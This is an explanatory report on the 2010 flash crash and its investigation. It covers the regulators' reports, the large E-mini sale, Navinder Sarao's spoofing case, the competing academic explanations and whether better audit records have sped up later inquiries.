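The preliminary report of 18 May already outlined the trade. The seller entered the market at about 2:32, finished by about 2:51, accounted for 9 percent of trading on average and placed only sell orders. CFTC and SEC staff added that this trader and others had made hedges of similar size before. They did not call the trade the cause, and they were right not to on the evidence they had. Berman later explained that half the contracts had been sold after 2:45, while the price was recovering, so prices and volumes alone could not show that the order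 had played a leading part.

Staff had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, though they did not exclude any of these completely. They kept six working hypotheses:

- Selling in index products such as the E-mini had spread to individual shares, or the other way round.
- Liquidity had collapsed generally, perhaps because electronic market makers withdrew.
- Different rules on different exchanges had made the collapse worse.
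- Stub quotes had allowed trades at absurd prices.
- Stop orders and orders to sell at any price had fed the decline.
- Something particular to exchange-traded funds had made them suffer more than other securities.

The third explanation was popular at the time. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share whose price was moving too fast, while other exchanges carried on, and some people thought this had diverted orders to places with few buyers. Several exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for exchange-traded funds, because it was responding slowly. CME Group favoured an explanation of this kind in its paper of 10 May, but the paper's own times fit badly for one of its three examples. Shares in the manufacturer 3M reached their low at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before New York slowed trading in them.

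Euromoney's *FX comment* found the 151 pages "not very illuminating". Some regulators were also dissatisfied. At the meeting on 24 May, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said he hated hearing people call such events a perfect storm, because that amounted to saying nobody knew what had happened.

### What took the other 135 days

US shares traded on many exchanges at once, and no single set of records covered them all. At the same meeting, Berman traced the history of one trade to show the committee what investigators would have to collect.

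| Record | Who held it | What it showed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades and best prices | New York Stock Exchange, in three databases | Completed trades, and the best offers to buy and sell | Three formats to merge |
| Order books | Each exchange | Offers waiting behind the best price | Staff had to rebuild them from each exchange's log of events |
| Audit trails | Each exchange | The type of order and the broker who entered it | Formats differed, and the trail stopped at the broker |
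| "Blue sheets" | Each broker | The customer behind an order | One hedge fund could appear under five names |
| In-house trades | Brokers that filled customers' orders themselves | Orders that never reached an exchange | Missing from the exchanges' order books |
| E-mini orders and trades | The Chicago exchange | The complete order book of one market | Staff had to ask intermediaries for account names |

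For the preliminary report, SEC staff had worked mostly with the databases in the first row. These covered trades in more than 19 billion shares and the best prices for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond of the day. To rebuild the order books, the staff had to handle tens of billions of additional items and, as Berman described it, almost pretend to be an exchange for the day.

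The number of files, as well as the volume of data, made the records difficult to review. By 24 May the CFTC had reviewed 25 gigabytes of E-mini records, which would have fitted on a memory stick at the time but were spread across more than 307,000 files averaging about 80 kilobytes each.

The clocks also limited what investigators could establish. Records carried times to the millisecond, but exchanges had warned the SEC not to trust their order. A trade stamped 3.567 seconds might have happened after one stamped 3.568, because clocks drifted and messages took different times to arrive. Published prices were also late. According to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), New York's quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes from 2:44. SEC staff dealt with the problem by grouping events, first by the second and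 later mostly by the minute. Berman accepted that this could hide brief events but thought it was more than enough for studying liquidity.

Richard Ketchum, the head of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had tried to piece together trading from the 2008 financial crisis. At the May meeting, he advised staff to start with a few very short critical moments instead of the whole period. This was a sensible way to get a first explanation sooner, but it required knowing which moments were critical.

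The CFTC assembled its futures data in a few weeks because one exchange held all of it. For shares, the SEC needed a dedicated team for three months. The SEC started collecting the data in June and didn't have it all in one database until mid-August. If the dates were 1 June and 15 August, this took 75 of the 147 days between the crash and the report, or about half.

Over the same weeks, from June to mid-August, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers, fund managers and exchanges, often for several hours, with three or four interviews a day at the peak. Berman did not say how many firms they interviewed in total. Most of those who had stopped buying said they did so because prices were moving too fast, because they were reaching their own limits on risk and losses, and because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real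 or the product of a data fault. They said the exchanges' differing rules, which the staff had expected to hear a great deal about, had not hindered them.

This was probably the most useful result of the summer's work, since it made an explanation that many people had found convincing in May look less important. Berman nevertheless blamed the delay on the data. He said that with a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all the exchanges, he could have given his October speech "a few months ago". That seems optimistic, because such a trail would show when a firm stopped buying but not why, and the SEC would still have had to interview the people who ran the programs. It might have started the interviews sooner, though, and asked better questions.

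### The explanation of 30 September

*Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) announced the release of the final report on 1 October. The report describes two separate collapses of liquidity, first in the E-mini and then in individual shares.

The E-mini market was already thinning when the sale began. Buyers' orders in the book totaled about 100,000 contracts in the morning but less than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. Traders could easily miss this because the quantity on offer near the current price had stayed steady all day. Only the full order book showed that buy orders at lower prices were disappearing.

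At 2:32 Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A program placed the orders at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. In the report's sequence of events, as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they absorbed the selling for about nine minutes. In the next three minutes they sold aggressively to get rid of what they had bought, and for a further minute and a half they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. The program measured only volume, and all of this trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

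According to CME Group, traders exchanged 73,880 E-minis between 2:30 and 2:35, and 276,094 between 2:45 and 2:50. Nine percent of volume was therefore about 6,600 contracts in the first period and 24,800 in the second. If volume had stayed at its 2:30 level, the program would have needed about 56 minutes to sell everything, instead of the roughly 19 it took.

A simple model shows how a program of this type can speed itself up. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the order, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. The volume in minute *t* is then

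V(t) = B + 0.09·m·V(t−1).

If *m* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*. If *m* is 10, it settles at ten times *B*, and above about 11 it keeps growing until the program has sold everything. The real market was far messier, and *m* would have changed from second to second, but the model shows why volume was a bad guide. The more often nervous traders resold the same contracts, the more the program sold, even though no new buyers had arrived who wanted to keep them.

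At 2:40, buy orders in the order book totaled about 15,000 contracts. Over the next four minutes or so, they fell to about 1,000, and the price fell too. The trading pause at 2:45:28 gave buyers time to return.

The collapse in shares came second. Buyers withdrew for the reasons they gave in the interviews, and brokers who normally filled their customers' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, where some could be filled only at stub quotes. The preliminary report had left open which collapse came first, and the SEC settled the question with order data it finished assembling in August.

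Berman said the data supported neither popular view of high-frequency trading firms, that they had forced the market down or that they had steadied it. Seventeen of these firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar value of shares traded that day, which was roughly normal. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers along with everyone else, and afterwards they traded considerably less.

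### Objections from CME Group and Nanex

Within a day of the report's release, CME Group (2010) replied that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume. It said the seller had accounted for less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the low, and had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. It added that the seller had sold in small quantities and that no one else in the market knew the order's full size.

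Nanex, a market data firm that had obtained the seller's trade records, similarly argued that the trades did not occur near the point where the crash began and were "practically absent during the torrential sell-off", as quoted in Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. There was also some doubt about whose algorithm made the trades. aiCIO's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* reported that it belonged to the seller's broker, Barclays Capital, and not to Waddell & Reed.

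Berman answered the critics on 13 October without disputing their figures. He said investigators already knew that the individual sales did not coincide with all the moves in price, and that their job would have been much easier if the sales and price moves had lined up. Investigators had found that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that its effect took a few minutes to spread. Gensler answered that much of the volume consisted of fast traders handing positions back and forth within seconds, which his economists called "hot potato" volume, in remarks reported by Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Only buyers who would keep the contracts could absorb the order.

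Gensler's reply answers the 1.3 percent figure fairly well. A sell order competes for the buyers available while it is being filled, and 75,000 contracts was more than one and a half times the total that buyers had in the book by mid-afternoon. New buyers keep arriving, so a seller who waited for them might have sold everything without trouble, but this program could not wait.

The figure of less than 5 percent is harder to reconcile with the official account. A program that sets its pace by the previous minute's volume takes a smaller share while volume is rising. But for that alone to cut its share from 9 percent to less than 5, volume would have had to average more than 80 percent above its level a minute earlier for three and a half minutes, which seems a lot. The program may therefore have limited its selling for some other reason during the worst of the fall, which would support Nanex.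 The order could still have contributed to the fall, since fast traders might have been reselling contracts they had bought from the program earlier.

CME Group had an interest in defending both its market and a customer, but others shared its doubts. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* reported that most attendees at an industry conference that autumn doubted that a single trade was responsible. Chilton (2010), himself a regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and described the sale as a shock to a market already running short of buyers. This is the most defensible reading of the official account, because earlier hedges of similar size had caused no crash.

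### The circuit breakers of June

The SEC approved a remedy while it was starting to collect its data. CME Group had urged Congress on 11 May to introduce circuit breakers for single shares across all exchanges. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to recover. By 24 May the exchanges' proposal was out for ten days of public comment, and Schapiro told the committee that a variety of factors had magnified the volatility "regardless of the triggering cause". The SEC approved the rule for shares in the S&P 500 on 10 June, according to the passage of the final report reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). That was 35 days after the crash and 112 days before the final report.

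The remedy did not depend on the cause found in September. It required knowing only that some shares had fallen absurdly far in minutes and that the E-mini had recovered after a pause, and both facts were available within days. The main dispute that could have affected its design was whether New York had done harm by slowing trading on its own. A pause on every exchange at once avoided that problem whichever side was right. If the cause had been a mistyped order or a data fault, a five-minute pause would still have given people time to notice, and if the fall had reflected real news, the pause would have done little harm.

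The rule would not have prevented the first collapse. The E-mini and the funds that track the S&P 500 fell by about 5 percent in five minutes, half the fall needed to trigger the rule, and the rule did not cover futures. It would have paused trading in shares such as Procter & Gamble during the second collapse, but its first version left out exchange-traded funds, which had been affected most. On 10 September the SEC extended the rule to the shares in the Russell 1000 index and some funds.

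By mid-October the breakers had paused trading in about a dozen shares, and Berman said that watching them had shown what to improve. From that experience, the industry was coming to prefer a system that would block trades outside a moving band of prices instead of stopping all trading in the share. He said either system treated only a symptom. The September findings mattered more for limits on selling programs that ignore price, a different kind of remedy that regulators could hardly have justified in June.

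The table gives the lag to each step as a multiple of the whole disturbance, which lasted 20 minutes, and of the steepest fall, which lasted five minutes.

| Date in 2010 | Step | Days after the crash | Multiple of 20 minutes | Multiple of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | CFTC chairman describes the large seller | 5 | 360 | 1,440 |
| 14 May | Press names the seller | 8 | 576 | 2,304 |
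| 18 May | Preliminary report | 12 | 864 | 3,456 |
| 10 June | SEC approves circuit breakers | 35 | 2,520 | 10,080 |
| 30 September | Final report | 147 | 10,584 | 42,336 |

The last row gives the time until the official explanation, but the cause was still disputed afterward. When the report came out, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group told WatersTechnology that there had been "no market manipulation". Five years later the US government alleged that a trader's spoofing had contributed to the crash, and academic studies have since disagreed about whether it did.

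## The 2015 spoofing case and the competing explanations of the flash crash

Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from his home in Hounslow, west London. British police arrested him there on 21 April 2015, 1,811 days after the flash crash, at the request of the US Department of Justice. According to Reuters' *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 'flash crash'* (2015), US regulators had never before alleged that market manipulation played a role in the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

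### How the orders moved with the market

E-mini prices move in ticks of a quarter of an index point, worth $12.50 per contract. Traders can see the total quantity waiting at the ten best prices on each side of the order book, but not who placed the orders. Many traders compare the two sides, either themselves or with trading programs. If sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders, these traders may expect the price to fall and sell before it does.

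The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015) describes four orders that Sarao placed just after noon, New York time, on 4 May 2010. The best offer, the lowest price at which anyone would sell, was 1,172.50. He offered 600 contracts at each of four prices, starting three ticks above that. The table shows those orders and where his program would have moved them if the best offer had fallen by one tick. The other sellers' quantities are invented.

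| Price | Other sellers' contracts | Sarao's contracts, best offer 1,172.50 | Sarao's contracts, best offer 1,172.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,174.00 | 700 | 600 | 0 |
| 1,173.75 | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| 1,173.50 | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| 1,173.25 | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| 1,173.00 | 700 | 0 | 600 |
| 1,172.75 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,172.50 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,172.25 | 0, then 700 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose buyers also want 700 contracts at each of their ten visible prices. Each side would show 7,000 contracts without Sarao's orders, which raise the sell side to 9,400. Yet buyers would have to take all 2,100 contracts at the three best prices before they could trade with him, and if the best offer rose, his program moved his orders up as well.

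The real orders stayed in the book for 12 minutes. The program changed each of them 152 times, and he then cancelled all four without selling a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which settled the civil case, records that the program took half a second on average to follow a price change. It placed 19,888 orders over the years the case covered, and only 90 of them traded even in part.

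Sarao made his money from other, genuine orders. While the program ran, he typically sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper. When he switched it off and the price recovered, he bought contracts and then sold them for more. On 4 May he bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823, or about $13.50 a contract, a little more than one tick.

He also placed orders for 188 or 289 contracts by hand and usually cancelled them within two seconds. From 2012 he used a second program that exploited the exchange's rule of filling orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived. Increasing an order's size sent it to the back of the queue, so the program added one contract to his order whenever enough others had joined behind it.

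### From the first emails to the sentence

Sarao began working with programmers in late 2008. In January 2009 he told one of them that a prototype had to work "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed", and a week later he wrote that he wanted to "spoof" the market down. In June he asked his software supplier for a "cancel if close function". After his arrest he maintained that his fake orders were only meant to throw off high-frequency traders who were trying to profit from his trades (Fortune, 2016), but that explanation is hard to reconcile with his emails about moving the market.

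The Chicago exchange first contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. On 23 March 2010 it alerted his broker to 1,613 error messages in five minutes about orders no longer in the book. The broker's compliance staff saw that he was using an automated program to delete a "huge amount of orders a second", and the broker told him this was not allowed. Sarao apologised and claimed he had been showing a friend what "high frequency geeks" did all day.

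The exchange also sent him a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, reminding him to enter orders in good faith. The letter was about the older orders from before the opening, not his trading that afternoon. On 25 May he told his broker that he had called the exchange and "told em to kiss my ass". When the German exchange Eurex asked about his cancellations that July, he replied that he entered and deleted every order by hand.

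The law firm Hagens Berman announced that a whistleblower it represented had prompted both the civil and the criminal case, and one of its lawyers told Bloomberg that the whistleblower had studied the crash. The investigation was under way by May 2014, when Britain's financial regulator sent Sarao a questionnaire at the CFTC's request.

| Date | Step | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2015 | Prosecutors file a sealed criminal complaint | 1,742 |
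| 17 April 2015 | CFTC files a sealed civil complaint | 1,807 |
| 21 April 2015 | Police arrest Sarao, and both complaints become public | 1,811 |
| 2 September 2015 | Grand jury indicts him on 22 counts | 1,945 |
| 9 November 2016 | He pleads guilty to two counts | 2,379 |
| 28 January 2020 | Judge sentences him to time served and a year of home detention | 3,554 |

### What the authorities alleged and what he admitted

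On 6 May Sarao's program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., New York time. It kept 3,000 contracts on offer, and later 3,600, which made up between 20 and 29 percent of the sell side of the book. When he cancelled these orders, they nearly equalled all the buy orders at the ten visible prices combined. Over the day he modified orders for more than 20 million contracts, while everyone else together modified fewer than 19 million.

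The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleged that Navinder Sarao had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and that the imbalance had contributed to "market conditions that caused" the price to fall by 3.61 percent. The price fell by that amount between 12:17 and 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the crash. In its press release, the CFTC (2015) extended the claim to conditions "that led to the Flash Crash". Prosecutors alleged that he had added to the imbalance, which the 2010 report had named as one cause among others, but none of them alleged that he had caused the crash on his own.

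The timing fits poorly with even this limited claim. Sarao cancelled the program's orders at 2:40:12, and the steepest fall began about a minute later. By the CFTC's own account, the price usually recovered when he switched the program off. He did keep placing orders by hand until about 2:45, and the earlier imbalance might already have frightened buyers away. But the pattern that had made him money on other days doesn't explain the last five minutes of the fall.

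In the criminal case, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted gaining at least $12.8 million. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* summarises his admissions about false supply and demand between 2009 and 2014 without mentioning the crash. The law against spoofing was not in force in May 2010, and the spoofing charge in the original complaint concerned a single day in March 2014.

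He conceded more in the civil settlement, where he admitted every allegation in the CFTC's complaint, including that he manipulated the price on at least 12 days, one of them 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). His admissions are good evidence of what he did and intended, but weak evidence about the crash, because he had strong reasons to settle and was no better placed than anyone else to know how thousands of other traders had reacted.

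### Why the 2010 report did not identify him

Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC who co-wrote the report, told Bloomberg that staff had based their study of the futures primarily on completed transactions. The brokerage firm Themis Trading quoted a Bloomberg article in which James Moser, the agency's acting chief economist in May 2010, said that spoofing wasn't part of the analysis. According to that article, the agency had never before worked through the exchange's order book.

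Staff did use the order book, since the report gives the number of contracts that buyers wanted at different times. They appear to have used it for totals and relied on completed trades to study how particular traders behaved. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) supports this reading. The report's account of the E-mini drew partly on the first version of that paper, and the researchers state that they did not observe orders that never traded.

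Sarao would have topped a list of changed orders, with more than half the market's total, but a list of completed trades showed him as just one of several very active traders, and he normally ended the day holding nothing. Every order carried a code identifying the trader, and Themis Trading's *The UK Flash Crash Spoofer Case Brings More Questions Than Answers* (2015) argued that regulators had only needed to examine this code. That is easier to see in hindsight. In the summer of 2010, staff were trying to explain why buyers had disappeared, which gave them no reason to look at unfilled sell orders.

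Even so, missing records don't explain this delay, though they partly explain the one for the shares. One exchange held all the orders, and its executive chairman told a Senate committee in 2014 that it kept a complete audit trail "of every message, every order and every trade". Timothy Massad, who chaired the CFTC in 2015, attributed the wait to the number of factors involved and the time it takes to put such cases together. Those may explain part of it, but investigators first needed a reason to look at cancelled orders, and an outsider apparently gave them one.

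### The large sale and the fast traders

Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether the fast traders could have absorbed the sale of 75,000 contracts that the 2010 report had blamed for the crash. They used every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that traded constantly but held little in the three days before the crash, and called the 16 most active ones high-frequency traders. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so the sale was more than ten times too large for the two groups to absorb.

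They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. While the price was falling, this relationship changed significantly for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. The high-frequency traders therefore kept to their usual behaviour, which did little to support the market even in normal conditions, and did not step in to stop the crash. They normally made about 34 percent of purchases at the best offer, but nearly 58 percent of the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose, which suggests that they were buying from slower traders whose offers were out of date. The journal received the paper in December 2010 and accepted it in June 2016, which was longer than the time between the crash and Sarao's arrest.

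Most of the excess selling went to another group, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs. Arbitrageurs buy E-minis when they are cheap compared with shares and sell the shares at the same time, which keeps the two prices together and spreads the selling over both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, present what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke. They had Waddell & Reed's trading records and order-book data sampled every 25 milliseconds. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, report that Menkveld and Yueshen date the break to about 2:44:27, a minute before the low, and the repair to about nine minutes later.

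At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the break cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and describes the seller as a victim of the crash, though the seller could also have triggered it. The break came about three minutes after the steep fall began, so it can't have started the fall, but it may help explain why the price lost another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds shortly before the low.

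Nanex had argued that the seller never placed orders that would trade immediately. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found in their records that half of the seller's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) looked for trouble earlier in the day. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the imbalance between buying and selling in each:

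VPIN = average of |buys − sells| / block volume.

A block of 1,000 contracts, 700 traded at buyers' initiative and 300 at sellers', would score 0.4 on VPIN. High values are supposed to show that market makers are trading against better-informed people and may soon withdraw. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the result as abnormal levels in the hours before the crash, which would mean the market was fragile well before the large sale began. But Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that VPIN peaked after the crash, so its value as a warning is doubtful.

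### How far the spoofing could have moved the price

Only Aldrich and colleagues tested the spoofing directly. They took the ten visible prices on each side of the E-mini book for 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, and asked whether an excess of sell orders predicted the price change over the next five seconds:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁·d(t−1) + error,

where r is the return and d is the number of sell orders minus the number of buy orders. An extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side, at the fourth to seventh best prices where Sarao usually placed his, went with a fall of 0.0135 basis points. That is less than a hundredth of a tick. With 6 May left out of the sample, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They contrasted it with the roughly 500 basis points that the E-mini lost in the crash.

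The contrast overstates their case, because it sets a five-second effect against a fall of several minutes, and Sarao's orders had been in the book for over two hours. From 12:17 to 2:40 there were about 1,710 five-second periods, including 324 after he added the last 600 contracts. If the effect simply accumulated, his orders would have lowered the price by

1,710 × 0.0135 × (3,000/2,400) + 324 × 0.0135 × (600/2,400) ≈ 30 basis points.

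The consent order also allows a rougher estimate. On average, the price fell by just over one tick during a seven-minute run of the program with about 2,000 contracts on offer. Scaled up to 3,000 contracts and 143 minutes, that comes to about 30 ticks, or about 65 basis points. Both estimates are only guesses at the scale, since the effect may fade and there were other reasons for the price to fall. Together they suggest that the program directly caused between a twelfth and a fifth of the decline before 2:40.

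An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs might have watched the deeper prices and driven other traders out of the market, which nobody can now disprove. But they also found similarly high imbalances on several days in late April and early May, when no crash followed. Lofchie notes in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* that the CFTC's evidence included a declaration by Terrence Hendershott, a Berkeley professor, about the program's effect that day. When Aldrich and colleagues used all ten prices, they found an effect similar in size and direction to Hendershott's, but it was not statistically significant.

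| Study | Records used | Large seller | Fast traders | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easley and colleagues | Completed trades | Sold into an already fragile market | Likely to withdraw under one-sided trading | Not examined |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Completed trades, by account | Sold far more than intermediaries could hold | Behaved as usual, with too little capacity to help | Could not be seen |
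| Aldrich and colleagues | All visible E-mini orders | Sufficient cause, given the state of the market | Made a crash likelier by outnumbering other traders | Probably not a necessary cause |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | Order-book samples and the seller's trades | Partly a victim | Arbitrage between markets failed | Not the focus |

The studies also explain the recovery differently. The 2010 report attributed it to the exchange's five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of SPY trades had been arriving increasingly late since the crash began. They also noticed that the recovery started just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the feed began to label the trades as late. Traders might have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may have allowed the feed to catch up.

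### A crime and a cause

To prove spoofing, the government must show that a trader meant to cancel an order when placing it. DeWaal (2015) explains in *London-Based Futures Trader Arrested, Sued by CFTC and Criminally Charged* that a traditional manipulation case also requires an artificial price. Neither requires a crash, so Sarao would have been just as guilty if the market had risen that afternoon.

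HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* pointed out that determining whether he was a cause of the crash would require replaying 6 May without his orders. A column reposted by the AI Incident Database objected that he kept spoofing for five more years without causing another crash. He ran the program on at least 442 trading days. This shows that spoofing was not enough by itself to cause a crash, but neither were large hedges, which had also gone through before without one. Both could still have mattered in a market that was already short of buyers.

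Many market specialists thought Sarao's part was minor. Eric Hunsader of Nanex told Fortune that if the crash was a cake recipe, Sarao was "a pinch of salt". IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* compared his $170–200 million of orders with the $4.1 billion sale. That comparison isn't quite fair, because spoof orders work by being seen, not by trading, but the price estimates above also suggest that his effect was small. The large sale into a thin market remains the best-supported explanation, though the spoofing may have contributed slightly.

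Attribution of the spoofing was complete by the guilty plea, 2,379 days after the crash, but there is still no agreed explanation of how the crash happened. Yueshen, writing about his paper with Menkveld, listed a large order, a technical glitch and a fraudulent trader as possible causes and conceded that "we still don't understand the true cause".

### What earlier knowledge would have changed

Congress banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, two months before the final report on the crash, and the ban took effect a year later. Congress did not need to know about Sarao to pass the law. Identifying him that summer would also have made little difference to the circuit breakers, which halted trading regardless of what caused a fall.

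Finding the spoofing sooner could have changed enforcement. The charges over Navinder Sarao's conduct in 2010 rested on fraud and manipulation laws that didn't depend on the new ban on spoofing, and his 2009 emails were strong evidence of intent. The consent order attributes at least $9.7 million of his profits to the layering program, and he might never have made most of that money. Regulators might also have pressed exchanges sooner to monitor cancelled orders. In November 2014 the CFTC was still telling two of CME Group's markets to keep developing ways to detect spoofing. Cases could move faster once the authorities were looking for spoofing. Michael Coscia, a US trader accused of spoofing between August and October 2011, settled with American and British regulators and CME Group in July 2013.

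The CFTC lists 10 May 2010, four days after the crash, among the days on which Sarao manipulated the price, so no inquiry into the crash could have been quick enough to prevent his next offence. Only the exchange or his broker could have stopped him by then, by acting on the cancellations they had noticed in March, which required no explanation of the crash. It is doubtful that this would also have prevented the crash, because the large sale would still have gone ahead in a market with few buyers.

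## Whether better records shortened later investigations

Many people concluded from the flash crash that failures take a long time to explain because records are poor. In *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, written for the campaign group Better Markets, Schiffrin (2025) says the SEC took months to reconstruct the crash "largely because it had neither the tools nor the data to do so". Gensler (2023), who had moved from the CFTC to chair the SEC, also pointed out that regulators in 2010 had no readily available consolidated order data. If that conclusion is right, investigations should have become quicker once records improved.

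### MIDAS and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC introduced its first new system, the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), in 2013. Until then, the easiest record to obtain was the consolidated tape, the public feed of US share prices. *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* (Flanagan, 2014) explains that the tape gives the best bid and best offer on each exchange but none of the orders waiting behind them. MIDAS collects the exchanges' own data feeds, which include those orders. The SEC's *MIDAS* reports that the system collects about a billion records a day of orders, changes, cancellations and trades, with times in microseconds. Staff no longer have to rebuild each exchange's order book from its logs, as they did in 2010.

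MIDAS does not show who placed an order. A broker may split a customer's order, send the parts to several exchanges and cancel some of them, and the feeds don't connect those steps.

The Consolidated Audit Trail was supposed to connect the records that different brokers and exchanges keep of the same order. According to FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, it covers every order, cancellation, modification and trade in US shares and exchange-listed options. Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 10,000 shares, and broker A passes 6,000 of them to broker B, which sends them to an exchange. Each of the three reports its own identifier for the order, and the system links these identifiers into a chain and gives the chain a single number. Investigators can therefore establish the sequence of steps within a chain without relying on anyone's clock.

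Clocks still matter for comparing one chain with another. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds of the national time standard, according to WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*, but brokers are allowed 50 milliseconds. The clocks of two compliant brokers could therefore differ by a tenth of a second. In Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock Sync Mandate*, the analyst David Weiss objected that a 50-millisecond window does little to detect trades that take less than one millisecond. He was right about disputes over which of two fast traders moved first. But a tenth of a second would have been precise enough for the flash crash, because SEC staff grouped most events by the minute.

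The best evidence for the record-keeping view is the audit trail's timetable. Firms report each day's activity by 8 a.m. the next day. Regulators can see the raw data by the second day and the corrected, linked version by the sixth. If such a system had existed in 2010, the SEC could have had most of its share data by mid-May instead of mid-August.

The Consolidated Audit Trail took far longer to build than the delay it was meant to remove. SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* dates the proposal to 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, approved the exchanges' plan to implement it in November 2016, and let brokers phase in their reporting from 2020. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that the system was fully in place, more than 14 years after the crash.

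The Consolidated Audit Trail also cost much more than expected. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with an initial budget of over $248 million for 2025. Cuts have since reduced the budget to about $156 million for 2026. Much of the overrun came from the volume of data. The plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day.

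Some of the cost-cutting measures, and a separate effort to protect investors' privacy, have made the trail less useful to investigators. Since January 2026 it no longer has to hold customers' names or account details. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across several brokers, but they must ask a broker who the customer is. The exchanges are also now allowed to delete data older than three years. Prosecutors filed their complaint against Navinder Sarao nearly five years after the flash crash, so under a three-year limit the records of that day's orders could have been gone by then, unless somebody had kept a copy.

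The audit trail leaves out futures, so it would not have included his orders anyway. It would have helped investigators explain the collapse in individual shares during the flash crash, but not the earlier collapse in the E-mini, because one exchange already held those records.

The future of the Consolidated Audit Trail is unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangement, and the replacement allows fees on brokers only until March 2028. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the system itself with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that firms would keep supplying substantially the same data. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.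 FINRA (2026) calls a consolidated trail essential to oversight, though a FINRA subsidiary operates the current one. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms and has led the opposition, calls the trail a "honeypot" of investors' information.

The audit trail was finished too late to test whether better records shortened the investigations of most market failures after the flash crash. MIDAS was ready for one of them, the disorderly opening of 24 August 2015. A less direct test is to compare failures whose records were all held by one firm with failures whose records were scattered.

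### When one firm held the records

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It announced the next day that newly installed trading software had sent erroneous orders. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* is the detailed public account, and it is dated 16 October 2013, 441 days after the failure.

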